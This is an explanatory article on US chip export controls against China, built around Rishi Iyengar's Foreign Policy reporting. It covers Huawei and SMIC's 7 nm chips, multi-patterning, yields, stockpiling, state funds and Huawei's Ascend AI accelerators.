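# Rishi Iyengar on Huawei, SMIC and whether US chip controls slow China's AI

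## Iyengar's reporting and the chip controls it covers

Rishi Iyengar is a staff writer at *Foreign Policy*, a US magazine on international affairs, where he covers the intersection of geopolitics and technology. According to Concordia's short biography, *Rishi Iyengar*, he previously reported for *Time* from Hong Kong for two years, then spent six years at CNN Business, as India editor in New Delhi and as a technology writer in San Francisco.

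A large story on that beat is the US effort to keep China from getting advanced computer chips. Since 2019 the US government has required licences, which it often refuses, for sales to China of a growing range of chips, chipmaking machines and chip software. These export controls began with Huawei, which makes phones and telecoms equipment, and now cover the whole country. Supporters expect the controls to slow China's work on artificial intelligence, while critics expect them to push China into building its own chip industry sooner.

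Iyengar's main article on the controls, *Biden Turns a Few More Screws on China's Chip Industry* (2023), came out on 19 October, two days after the US government tightened them. It reported how analysts and US chip companies reacted. A second article, "The Tech Hawks Took Down TikTok. Now What?" (2024), is about Silicon Valley and Washington finding common ground on China. Iyengar probably wrote or co-wrote it, since its photograph in Foreign Policy's *U.S.-China Competition* list also appears among the articles on the magazine's author page, *Rishi Iyengar*.

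The magazine has run other pieces on the same subject, but they should not be credited to Iyengar without a byline. One is an August 2024 interview with Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary. Another, published on 5 May 2025, covered new licensing requirements for the H20, a chip that the US company Nvidia sold to China. Nvidia expected the requirements to cost it $5.5 billion, according to *Is It Too Late to Slow China's AI Development?* (2025), a notice from the Georgetown research centre CSET. CSET's strategy director, Helen Toner, contributed to the magazine article.

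### Foundries, process nodes and AI

Many companies that design chips have them made by a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. Rhodium Group, a research firm, contrasts foundries with integrated device manufacturers such as Texas Instruments, which design chips and make them in their own factories. The leading foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, whose customers have included Apple, Qualcomm and Huawei's design unit, HiSilicon. The largest foundry in China is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation, or SMIC.

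This division of labour gave the US government an opening, because a company like HiSilicon can employ excellent designers and still have no chips to sell if no foundry will take its orders.

Foundries differ in how fine a pattern they can put on silicon. The industry sorts manufacturing into generations, or process nodes, and names each one in nanometres (nm), or billionths of a metre. A smaller number means a more advanced generation, so 7 nm comes after 14 nm. The number no longer matches the length of any part of the chip. Each generation fits more transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, into the same area and uses less electricity per operation.

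AI needs those gains because training a model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Developers run thousands of specialised chips, called AI accelerators, side by side for weeks or months. Older chips can do the same calculations, but developers need more of them, along with more power and wiring. Denying a country advanced chips therefore makes large-scale training slower and more expensive, and at some point impractical, though not impossible in principle. Sheehan (2022), in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, described the effect more strongly, writing that that year's rules would largely deprive China of the computing power it needs to train AI at scale.

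### Huawei and SMIC, 2019 to 2020

In May 2019 the Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations whose activities it considers harmful to US national security or foreign policy. Nobody may sell controlled goods to a listed organisation without a licence, so Huawei lost access to key US chips. Washington was also urging allies to keep Huawei's equipment out of their 5G networks, arguing that China could use it for spying. Huawei has repeatedly denied this.

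The listing still allowed HiSilicon to design its own chips with US software and TSMC to make them in Taiwan. The Commerce Department closed that route in May 2020. TechCentral reported that the amended rule was meant to "strategically target" Huawei's purchases of chips that are the direct product of certain US software and technology. Foreign companies that used US chipmaking equipment now needed a US licence before they could supply certain chips to Huawei. The rule covered TSMC because it relied on such equipment.

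The official case for the rule went well beyond spying. A week later, the State Department published *U.S. National Security Export Controls and Huawei* (Ford, 2020), which placed the rule within a great-power competition with China. Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, accused Beijing of exploiting firms such as Huawei to steal and divert foreign technology.

Huawei could still buy finished chips that other companies had designed, until the department extended the rule to these off-the-shelf chips in August 2020. By September Huawei had lost access to TSMC's advanced production, which threatened the company's survival because it sold smartphones. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2020) that month saw no real alternative for Huawei, because SMIC was two or three generations behind TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

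SMIC was still the obvious place for Huawei to turn, and in December 2020 the Commerce Department added it to the Entity List too. The restriction was narrower than a full ban. According to an analysis of Huawei's later phones by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, the controls on the two companies were explicitly meant to stop them from designing and making chips more advanced than 10 nm, and from producing 5G chips. SMIC also could not get extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest chip patterns and which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Advanced chips typically require these machines, according to RSIS (2023), a Singapore school of international studies. SMIC could still buy much of the equipment for older generations of chips, and this exception later proved important.

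### The rules of 7 October 2022

Earlier controls had named companies. President Joe Biden's administration changed both the target and the aim. The Atlantic Council's *United States–China semiconductor standoff* treats a speech by Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, on 16 September 2022 as the clearest statement of the shift. The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of China, an approach Sullivan called a "sliding scale". Now it would keep "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Sullivan added that export controls could impose costs on adversaries and even weaken them on the battlefield.

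Three weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, published rules for China as a whole. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* called them the most expansive export control action in decades and said they were meant to restrict China's access to high-end chips with potential military uses, its ability to develop and maintain supercomputers, and its ability to manufacture advanced chips.

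The rules required a licence to sell AI chips above certain performance thresholds to China. The ban covered any chip whose maker had used US technology, software or equipment, wherever it was made, as a commentary in Foreign Policy (2023) explained. Nvidia and its US rival AMD could no longer sell their best AI chips to Chinese customers. According to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, news of this had begun to come out on 1 September, and the partial disclosure caused weeks of confusion before the full policy appeared.

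The rules on manufacturing went further than any earlier controls. They barred equipment sales to Chinese factories working at advanced nodes. Lee's *New Huawei phone raises questions about US quest to curb China's chip sector* gives the threshold as 14 nm and below. The rules also restricted the supply of components to China's own toolmakers, so that Chinese firms could not easily build the equipment themselves.

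The rules also barred "US persons", meaning citizens and permanent residents, from supporting advanced chip production in China in any way. The Atlantic Council describes hundreds of engineers from American companies, including the toolmakers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, suddenly leaving their posts at Chinese chip firms. SMIC and the memory makers ChangXin and Yangtze Memory lost staff this way. The ban extended to the many Taiwanese and Chinese engineers with US green cards whom China had spent years recruiting.

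Observers disagreed about the purpose of the controls. The administration insisted that it wanted only to limit China's ability to make cutting-edge chips for weapons and other strategic technologies, not to cripple the Chinese chip industry. But according to the summary of Sheehan's article, the rules aimed to "fatally undermine" China's chipmaking. Dylan Patel of the consultancy SemiAnalysis spoke of a "full-scale technological economic cold war".

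The administration's description is accurate for older chips, which Chinese factories could keep making and which go into cars, appliances and industrial equipment. It fits less well with the limits on components for Chinese toolmakers. Those limits affect whether China can ever have an advanced chip industry of its own, and they match Sullivan's goal of "as large a lead as possible" better than a narrow military purpose.

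Much of the equipment came from allied countries, so the plan also depended on them. The Netherlands blocked exports of EUV machines, and both it and Japan later restricted other chipmaking tools. But their rules were looser. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* points out that Japan had no equivalent of the Entity List and required licences for 23 types of technology without naming China as a country of concern. Dutch controls covered only a small number of products. Neither country applied its rules to production abroad as the United States did, so companies could still trade with China through overseas subsidiaries.

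China had little to replace the foreign machines with. Its most advanced maker of lithography equipment, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, announced in the summer of 2023 that it would start delivering a machine for the 28 nm node, which is several generations behind those used by the leading foundries.

### The tightening of October 2023

The weak point of the chip rules was their threshold. Under the 2022 version, a chip needed a licence only if it met two criteria. Its computing speed, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved, had to reach 4,800, and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips had to reach 600 gigabytes per second.

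Nvidia's A100, a standard chip for training AI at the time, crossed both thresholds. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 4,992, and it exchanges data at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version for China that had the same computing speed but a data link of 400 gigabytes per second, which was slow enough to make it legal. Nvidia later did the same with the A100's successor, the H100, and sold the result as the H800.

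On 17 October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the second test. Computing speed alone could now make a chip require a licence, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. The department also added a measure of computing speed relative to chip area, to stop buyers getting round the limit by combining many smaller chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) says this revision and another in December 2024 fixed loopholes and further restricted China's imports of chipmaking tools. A Commerce Department official justified the policy that month by saying China was trying to divert civilian technology, particularly in computing and AI, into military supercomputers and into surveillance linked to human rights abuses.

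Emily Kilcrease, who directed the energy, economics and security programme at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Iyengar that the new rules did not "shift the landscape as significantly" as those of 2022. She saw the earlier rules as a fundamental change of policy, and said the administration seemed to have stepped back from it a little, at least in its rhetoric. Iyengar wrote that the US companies likely to feel the new controls most "don't appear to be pressing the panic button, at least publicly".

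CSIS, however, wrote that the October 2023 rules "substantially tightened" the restrictions. The two judgements are compatible. Kilcrease was talking about the principle of the policy, which had not changed since 2022. But the change was large for Chinese companies that had been training models on A800s, because they lost the best chips they could still legally buy. The rules also affected video gamers. When Nvidia limited Chinese distribution of a popular gaming graphics card, some online shops in China raised its price to between $5,500 and $6,900, about three times Nvidia's own price.

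Even the tighter rules governed sales and had much less control over what happened to the chips afterwards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a paper from April 2026, says the controls rely on someone being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, detect shipments through third countries, and stop a barred company from renting the same computing power through the cloud. It finds that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities. The US government had already proposed rules to restrict such cloud services when the paper came out.

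Events had already put the policy in doubt before Iyengar's article appeared. On 29 August 2023, while Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei quietly released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm chip made by SMIC. *Export Controls Are Only a Short-Term Solution to China's Chip Progress* (Hogan, 2023) described panic in Washington. The chip was more advanced than the 10 nm limit that the Entity List controls were supposed to enforce, and SMIC had made it without an EUV machine. This raised the question of whether China could make chips in the numbers and at the quality that AI requires, despite the controls.

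The other question is whether the controls make China try harder to produce its own chips and, if so, whether the extra effort makes up for what it has lost. China's leader, Xi Jinping, had long wanted the country to design and make its own chips, and in March 2023 he again called for greater self-reliance in science and technology. But Chinese companies had little commercial reason to use domestic suppliers as long as they could buy better chips from Nvidia and better manufacturing from TSMC. The Soufan Center (2023) reported sceptics' argument that the controls would force China to develop advanced production faster.

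## How SMIC made a 7-nanometre chip for Huawei's phone

Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro seven weeks before Iyengar's article on the tightened rules. Within days of Raimondo's visit to China, news broke that TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to study them, had examined the phone with Bloomberg News. The phone had a 7 nm processor called the Kirin 9000S. Features of the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, pointed to SMIC as the manufacturer, according to CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip*.

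The chip brought Huawei back into the 5G phone market, which the controls had nearly shut it out of. In CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, Gregory Allen reports that Huawei sold 240 million phones in 2019 but early in 2023 hoped to sell only 30 million that year. It later raised the forecast to about 40 million, roughly half of them with the new 7 nm chips.

Before the Kirin 9000S, SMIC made 7 nm chips for cryptocurrency mining, which are easier to make because they lack the dense memory of a phone processor. It was selling them by July 2022, and possibly a year earlier. SMIC made the mining chips with a process it called N+1 and the Kirin 9000S with an improved version called N+2. Allen notes that SMIC had been working on N+2 since at least early 2020, so much of the development came before the October 2022 rules.

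### Printing 7 nm patterns without EUV

A factory builds a chip in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. For each layer, a lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a light-sensitive coating. Chemicals remove part of the coating, and other machines then etch away the uncovered material or deposit new material on it. SMIC's 7 nm process has more than 60 lithography layers, about 40 of them critical, according to *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, an analysis from the consultancy SemiAnalysis (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023).

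The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. Engineers measure a set of parallel lines by its pitch, the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. The smallest half-pitch that a machine can print in one exposure is:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The best DUV machines reach 1.35 by keeping a film of water between the lens and the wafer. The factor k1 covers the rest of the process, including the mask and the coating. It cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure, and the practical limit is about 0.28. For DUV light of 193 nm, the formula gives 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or about 40 nm. One exposure can therefore print lines at a pitch of about 80 nm.

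A 7 nm chip needs much finer lines than that. Its transistors contain fins, upright ridges of silicon that carry the current. TSMC's original 7 nm process generally spaces them 33 nm apart, according to *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026). EUV machines have a smaller numerical aperture, 0.33, but their light has a wavelength of only 13.5 nm. By the same formula, their half-pitch is about 11 nm, so in principle they can print such fins in one exposure.

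With DUV, a factory has to make the fine lines in stages. One common method, self-aligned double patterning, works like this:

1. The lithography machine prints temporary lines at a pitch it can manage, such as 80 nm.
2. Other machines coat these lines with a thin film, then etch the film so that it remains only on the sides of each line.
3. Another etch removes the temporary lines. Two strips of film now stand where each line was, at a pitch of 40 nm.
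4. The factory uses the strips as a stencil to etch the material below.

In quadruple patterning, the factory repeats the second and third steps, using the strips as new temporary lines, which halves the pitch again to 20 nm. Ahmad and Wagner found evidence of this when they cut through a chip made with N+3, SMIC's successor to N+2. They worked out that SMIC had printed lines at a pitch of 128 nm and divided that by four, which gave fins about 32 nm apart.

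A factory can also expose one layer several times, with each mask filling in the gaps left by the last. CSIS estimated that SMIC might make three or four passes with a DUV machine where a coarser chip would need one. TSMC was already mass-producing 7 nm chips with DUV, without EUV, by 2018. SMIC's N+2 process is reputedly a close copy of TSMC's, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*.

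The extra passes require more machine time, energy and maintenance, and they add errors. If a second exposure lands a few nanometres out of place, lines that should be separate can touch, and in the self-aligned method an uneven film produces unevenly spaced lines. Patel and colleagues estimated that making 5 nm chips, the next generation after 7 nm, without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55% to 60%. Lithography makes up only about 30% of the cost of processing a wafer, so the total would rise by a little under 20%, plus the cost of any additional defective chips. They thought China's subsidies could cover the extra cost.

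They did not expect a shortage of DUV machines to hold SMIC back either. They had heard that its first 7 nm factory would have 15 advanced DUV machines by mid-2024. They assumed that each could expose 165 layers an hour, half of what ASML advertised, and that each wafer needed 60 exposures. At that rate, the 15 machines could process about 41 wafers an hour, or 30,000 a month. The assumed speed is cautious, but the estimate is generous in allowing no time for repairs.

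### Why a phone chip says little about AI chips

Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, determines how many of those wafers turn into products. A simple formula relates it to the size of the chip:

Y = exp(−A × D)

Here A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. The formula assumes that defects land at random, and it gives the probability that a chip has none. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, about 61% of 1 cm² phone chips would have no fatal defects, compared with about 4% of 6.5 cm² AI chips.

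The estimates of SMIC's yield in 2023 were very far apart. CSIS wrote that it could be as low as 15%. Patel and colleagues rejected a figure of 10% that was going around and cited "soft remarks" from sources in China that suggested about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, roughly twice TSMC's level on comparable or newer processes. The formula shows what each estimate would mean:

| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² phone chip | Yield of a 6.5 cm² AI chip |
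|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (the figure SemiAnalysis heard) | 87% | 40% |
| 0.5 (illustration) | 61% | 4% |
| 1.9 (implied by a 15% phone yield) | 15% | 0.0004% |

Huawei could have launched an expensive phone under any of the conditions in the table, at least with enough state support. It could have made large AI chips in volume only under those near the top. Real yields for large chips are usually better than the formula gives, because defects tend to cluster and designers can switch off a faulty section and sell the rest of the chip. But these effects are too small to close the gap between the first and last rows.

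Patel and colleagues had some physical evidence for their optimism, though they admitted that none of it was "bullet proof". The transistors and lower wiring looked clean in TechInsights' images, and Chinese users reported little difference in performance between phones of the same model. A factory with poor yield often has to accept weaker chips, which makes performance vary more from phone to phone.

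Their estimate for AI chips was less cautious. They wrote that 30,000 wafers a month could supply more than 10 million Nvidia H100 dies a year, even at a 50% yield. But an H100 die measures about 8.1 cm², and at 0.14 defects per cm² the formula gives a yield of 32%. SMIC would have had to improve its process or salvage many faulty chips to reach 50%.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, guessed that the yield was "not a complete joke", because Huawei had little to gain from selling a few thousand phones at an enormous loss. But it also considered that Huawei might have hurried the launch to persuade the Chinese government to keep paying for advanced chips through a new $40 billion fund.

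### What analysts concluded about the controls

Two weeks after the launch, Patel and colleagues said that the controls were failing. They accused SMIC of buying equipment for "28nm" production, which the rules allowed, and using it for 7 nm. Most machines for making 7 nm chips can also make 28 nm chips. The lithography rules had a similar gap, since SMIC could still import ASML's 1980i series, which TSMC had used to make more than 100,000 7 nm wafers a month. *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls*, a ChinaTalk conversation with SemiAnalysis, includes the complaint that the US government handed out licences "like candy".

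Allen agreed that the rules had gaps. Allen thought the chip was a real advance and showed that the controls had not achieved everything their designers wanted, but rejected Chinese state media's claim that the controls were strategically useless.

Allen traced much of the problem to the phrase "uniquely required" in SMIC's Entity List entry of December 2020. The Commerce Department would by default deny licences only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below. Almost no machine fits that description, because factories can sometimes reuse more than 90% of their equipment between the 14 nm and 10 nm generations. Suppliers pointed this out in their applications, and the department often granted the licences. Between November 2020 and April 2021 it approved 188 licences for sales to SMIC, worth nearly $42 billion. Some machines needed no licence because US companies had built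 them in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. According to Allen's industry sources, the department became much stricter with SMIC's most advanced factories after August 2021. Douglas Fuller, an academic who studies China's chip industry, also blamed loose licensing of tools.

Later reporting supported this account. In March 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that SMIC had used machines from Applied Materials and Lam Research to make Huawei's 7 nm chip (Fortune, 2024). Both companies are leading suppliers of the etching and deposition equipment that multi-patterning relies on.

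The phone is strong evidence that the 2020 restrictions on SMIC were badly written. It is weaker evidence about the rules of October 2022, because SMIC had already bought many of its machines and done much of the work on N+2 by then. Allen wrote that the 2022 rules were meant to push Chinese factories back to generations older than 14 nm, but by August 2023 SMIC had moved forward instead. The rules had more effect on the chipmaker Yangtze Memory, which had to give up its plans for a 232-layer memory chip, at least for a time.

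The chip also showed how much SMIC still needed from abroad. Industry experts told Allen that China's toolmakers together could supply less than 10% of the types of advanced equipment in a 7 nm factory. Huawei had probably designed the chip with pirated American software, because US suppliers had been unable to renew its licences since 2020. Many critics of the controls wanted them tightened because of this dependence. Patel and colleagues listed 20 possible restrictions, including limits on etching gases and machine servicing. They thought a full set could still stop the Chinese industry, but said they were not advocating any in particular.

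A group of Republicans in Congress, led by Michael McCaul, also pressed for tougher measures in a letter of 14 September 2023, calling for a full blockade of Huawei and SMIC and criminal prosecutions of their executives. Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights argued in The China Project's *Huawei's made-in-China smartphone has Washington scratching its head* (2023) that tighter restrictions would only make China work harder to find ways round them. He added that lost sales in China would leave American, European and Japanese companies with less money for research.

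Commerce secretary Raimondo played down the phone. On 19 September 2023 she said the US government had "no evidence" that China could make 7 nm chips at scale. In April 2024 she told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that the phone's chip was years behind American ones, and took this as a sign that the controls were working. She was right that the chip was years behind, since TSMC and Samsung were already making 3 nm chips when the Mate 60 Pro came out. But the Entity List had set the limit at 10 nm, and by that measure the controls had failed.

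### Huawei's later phone chips

Many experts thought in 2023 that the Mate 60 Pro might be a one-off, because Huawei and its suppliers would struggle to make advanced chips in volume. Huawei launched the Pura 70 in April 2024, the same month as Raimondo's interview. TechInsights took it apart and found a newer processor, the Kirin 9010. It had "high confidence" that SMIC had made the chip on an N+2 process, as Fortune (2024) reported. More phones followed:

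| Phone | Release | Processor | SMIC process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mate 60 Pro | August 2023 | Kirin 9000S | N+2 |
| Pura 70 | April 2024 | Kirin 9010 | N+2 |
| Mate 70 Pro | November 2024 | Kirin 9020 | N+2 |
| Mate 80 Pro Max | Late 2025 | Kirin 9030 Pro | N+3 |
| Mate 90 Pro Max | October 2026 | Kirin 9050 Pro | Probably N+3, with N+2 for memory |

Five flagship processors in just over three years show that the first was not a one-off. They also make CSIS's 2023 prediction that 7 nm production would be unsustainable look less plausible. Its warning that production would be unprofitable could still be right, because the number of processors is not evidence of their yield or cost.

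The move to N+3 was a limited improvement. SMIC reduced the height of its standard cells (the basic blocks of a chip's layout) and the spacing of its transistor gates by about 9.5% each, which cut the area of a cell by about 18%. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) classed N+3 as an extension of 7 nm technology and found it "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Patel and colleagues had forecast that Huawei and SMIC would produce a "true 5nm" chip in 2025 or 2026, on a process they also called N+3. They were right about the timing, but the process was not 5 nm.

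To see how far the controls had set SMIC back, Ahmad and Wagner compared the Kirin 9030 with a cheap MediaTek phone chip made on TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process. The two processes had about the same transistor density, but SMIC needed far more aggressive multi-patterning to achieve it, and its process was more expensive and less mature. TSMC had N6 in volume production in 2020, so SMIC was still about five years behind, much as it had been with the Kirin 9000S.

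SMIC's N+3 process has 38% lower transistor density than Intel's far newer 18A, as Tom's Hardware pointed out, even though this teardown found that the finest wiring on N+3 has a tighter pitch, at 32.5 nm against 36 nm. The phone's performance shows the gap more clearly than wiring pitch, which could easily mislead. Apple's low-power core did 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while using 1 watt instead of 4.5, which makes it more than five times as efficient. Part of that difference comes from Apple's better core design rather than SMIC's manufacturing.

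Huawei has since tried to increase transistor density by stacking one die on top of another. It launched the Mate 90 series on 1 October 2026. *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* (Chu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, described the top model's Kirin 9050 Pro as the first mass-produced flagship chip to fully use "logic folding". This stacking technique replaces long horizontal wires with short vertical ones. Huawei claims that it raises transistor density by 55% at the same process node and cuts the power use of the chip's AI processor by 66%, according to *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (Li, 2026).

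IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, gives Huawei's figures as 155 million transistors per square millimetre before logic folding and 238 million after. If the second figure counts both layers over the area of one, each layer averages only 119 million. The Kirin 9050 Pro's two dies measure about 121 mm² each, or 241 mm² together, whereas Ahmad and Wagner measured the Kirin 9030 at about 140 mm². Each phone therefore uses about 70% more silicon, and SMIC has to process more wafers to supply the same number of phones.

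Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, noted that a teardown found mostly cache and input-output circuits on the lower die. Despite the name LogicFolding, then, Huawei has not yet stacked much of the computing logic. Qualcomm, an American company, will nevertheless license the patents, Bloomberg reported. The research firm Bernstein estimated that the new chip cut Apple's lead in mobile processors from about four years to three, though yield and heat remain problems for mass production. Huawei uses the chip only in the Mate 90 Pro Max and more expensive versions, which one Chinese commentator took as a sign that few of the finished two-die packages work.

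## Stockpiles, state money and Huawei's AI chips

SMIC could make Huawei's phone chips without EUV partly because it already owned so many other foreign machines. Chinese companies have since stocked up before a series of new controls. They have had time because months often pass between a rule's announcement and its enforcement.

The rules on chipmaking machines were especially slow to take effect. The United States reached a deal with Japan and the Netherlands in January 2023, but Japan's rules took effect only in July and the Dutch ones on 1 January 2024 (War on the Rocks, 2023). Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, describe such delays as routine. Washington usually exempts Japanese and Dutch companies from its own equipment rules because their governments have export controls too, but those governments often match a new US rule six months late, or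 never. Meanwhile, American toolmakers lose their Chinese orders, and Japanese ones charge extra for rush orders.

### Buying machines, chips and memory early

According to Quartz (2024), China imported nearly $40 billion worth of chipmaking machines in 2023, close to the record of just over $41 billion set in 2021. Hsiao, in *China imports over 400 lithography machines from the Netherlands*, gives a figure of $27.4 billion, which excludes equipment for making wafers and displays. On this narrower count, imports rose 46% in a year.

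Much of the buying came just before the Dutch rules took effect. Taipei Times (2024) reported that in December 2023, the last month before the deadline, China imported $1.1 billion of Dutch lithography equipment, almost 1,000% more than a year earlier. The economist Sander Tordoir, quoted in the Centre for European Reform's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, described a buying spree before access was cut off.

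China kept buying machines after the deadline, importing $25.9 billion worth in the first seven months of 2024, up from $18 billion in the same months of 2023, according to customs data reported by Mobile World Live. At that pace, imports for the full year would have reached about $44 billion, more than the 2021 record.

Not all of this was stockpiling. The 2021 record came before the nationwide rules, and Tom's Hardware's *China's chipmaking tool purchases skyrocket* says the machines China bought in early 2024 were mostly for older generations of chips. But some machines sold for older generations can also make 7 nm chips, as SMIC had shown.

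Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, according to Patel and colleagues, and became the world's fourth-largest customer after buying almost none in 2022. The memory maker ChangXin, or CXMT, expected to be added to the Entity List that year and bought several years' worth of tools. It was still not on the list in September 2025.

China's total chip imports had their steepest fall on record in 2023, which Taipei Times put down to a weak economy, so there was no general rush to hoard finished chips. But Nvidia sold about a million H20 AI accelerators to China in 2024, according to an article on the industry forum SemiWiki. Huawei also got more than 2.9 million dies for its own AI chips from TSMC, in violation of the export controls. Epoch AI, a research group, says Huawei bought roughly $500 million of wafers through Sophgo, which Epoch calls a shell company.

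The biggest rush was for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to an AI accelerator and consists of stacks of memory dies placed right beside the processor. On 2 December 2024 the Commerce Department announced controls on HBM sales to China, with full compliance due by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates. They put China's total stockpile at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators. News of the controls had been coming out for months, so buyers had more than four weeks to prepare.

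The day after the announcement, Welch and Schneider (2024) suggested in ChinaTalk that stockpiling might already have made the new rules partly obsolete. They were largely right about 2025, because Huawei built most of that year's accelerators with foreign memory. But each 910C uses about eight memory stacks, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

A stockpile of machines lasts longer because each machine can process wafers for years. But the machines still need spare parts and skilled servicing, and they cannot print finer patterns than their design allows. According to Rhodium Group, ASML and Tokyo Electron still service equipment that SMIC relies on. If their governments stopped this servicing, SMIC's existing machines would become less productive.

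Relying on old stock also keeps a chip designer on older designs. Huawei's stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is mostly HBM2E, a generation that doesn't suit the Ascend 950DT, its newest accelerator with HBM. Huawei is probably using what remains to make more 910Cs.

### National chip funds

China had a policy of building its own chip industry before the US imposed its controls. In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines for the industry, and the government set up a national fund to invest in it. The Made in China 2025 industrial plan followed in 2015. American Affairs, a US policy journal, treats these measures as a turning point towards less dependence on foreign suppliers.

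The first fund had 138.7 billion yuan and the second, in 2019, had 200 billion, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Sweeps Semiconductor Equipment Market*. The third came in May 2024, after the nationwide controls. Mueller puts it at $47 billion in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* and describes it as the latest step towards self-sufficiency. It is about as large as the first two funds combined. The finance ministry contributed 60 billion yuan, and the other investors include the state tobacco company.

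The policy's aim did not change after 2022, but the government spent more and directed more of the money at the gaps that the controls had created. The third fund invested $2 billion in CXMT, China's best hope for HBM. According to American Affairs, the industry has resisted central planning, so Beijing relies on partnerships with companies, targeted funding and "greater leeway" for Huawei and a few others to work on the technologies that Washington restricts.

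Chinese companies still bought foreign technology where they could. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* calls this a "portfolio approach", in which Beijing pays for domestic production as a hedge while companies keep using better foreign products.

### What Chinese toolmakers can supply

Chinese toolmakers have improved since 2023, when experts thought they could supply less than 10% of the equipment types in a 7 nm factory. The opinion article *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (Khalid, 2026) cites a February 2026 analysis that found the sector more mature than would have seemed plausible a few years earlier.

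Progress varies a lot from step to step. Hwatsing is a strong Chinese supplier of machines that polish wafers flat. In March 2026, another company, Naura, unveiled a hybrid bonder, which joins two dies by their copper contacts, as Huawei's logic folding requires.

Unveiling a machine is much easier than supplying it in volume, however, and Chinese factories are still buying foreign bonders. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of one type of bonder, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Epoch AI divides die stacking into eight steps and names only foreign companies as key suppliers for each. The export controls don't cover most of this equipment, so China can import it for now.

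Lithography is the largest gap. China cannot buy EUV machines, and Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. If so, SMIC could not exceed the density of a 5 nm process this decade, and even reaching that density would require extensive multi-patterning.

Huawei is trying to close such gaps itself. According to Patel and colleagues, it created a tool company, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines, and SiCarrier has raised $2.8 billion. Huawei has also bought more than $9 billion of tools, including a lot of foreign equipment, partly to use in its own factories and partly to take apart and copy.

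### The Ascend series

Huawei's AI accelerators are the test of this spending. In the August 2024 interview with *Foreign Policy*, Raimondo still spoke of doubts that China could make 7 nm chips at scale. Within weeks, the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei would soon introduce the Ascend 910C and was comparing it to Nvidia's best, as Responsible Statecraft noted.

The 910C combines two dies of the earlier 910B in one package. It entered mass production in early 2025, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). A teardown found dies made by TSMC and memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix, so the 910C was weak evidence of self-reliance. SMIC was making Ascend dies too, but Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without the dies from TSMC.

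In September 2025 Huawei published a three-year plan for its Ascend AI chips. It plans to release two versions of the Ascend 950 in 2026, the 960 in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028. RUSI's *Huawei's 'Spare Tyre 2.0' and the Limits of US Sanctions* calls publishing the plan unusual for such a secretive company and describes it as a challenge to Nvidia.

Estimates of how many Ascend chips Huawei makes vary widely. *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (IEEE ComSoc, 2025) includes one set of figures from Bloomberg's unnamed sources.

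| Year | Estimated output | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 507,000 | Patel and colleagues |
| 2025 | 805,000, including 653,000 910Cs | Patel and colleagues |
| 2025 | 800,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2025 | About 300,000 910Cs | Bloomberg's sources |
| 2026 | 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, using only CXMT's HBM | Patel and colleagues |
| 2026 | 600,000 910Cs, and up to 1.6 million dies for all Ascends | Bloomberg's sources |
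| 2026 | 1.5 million | Epoch AI |

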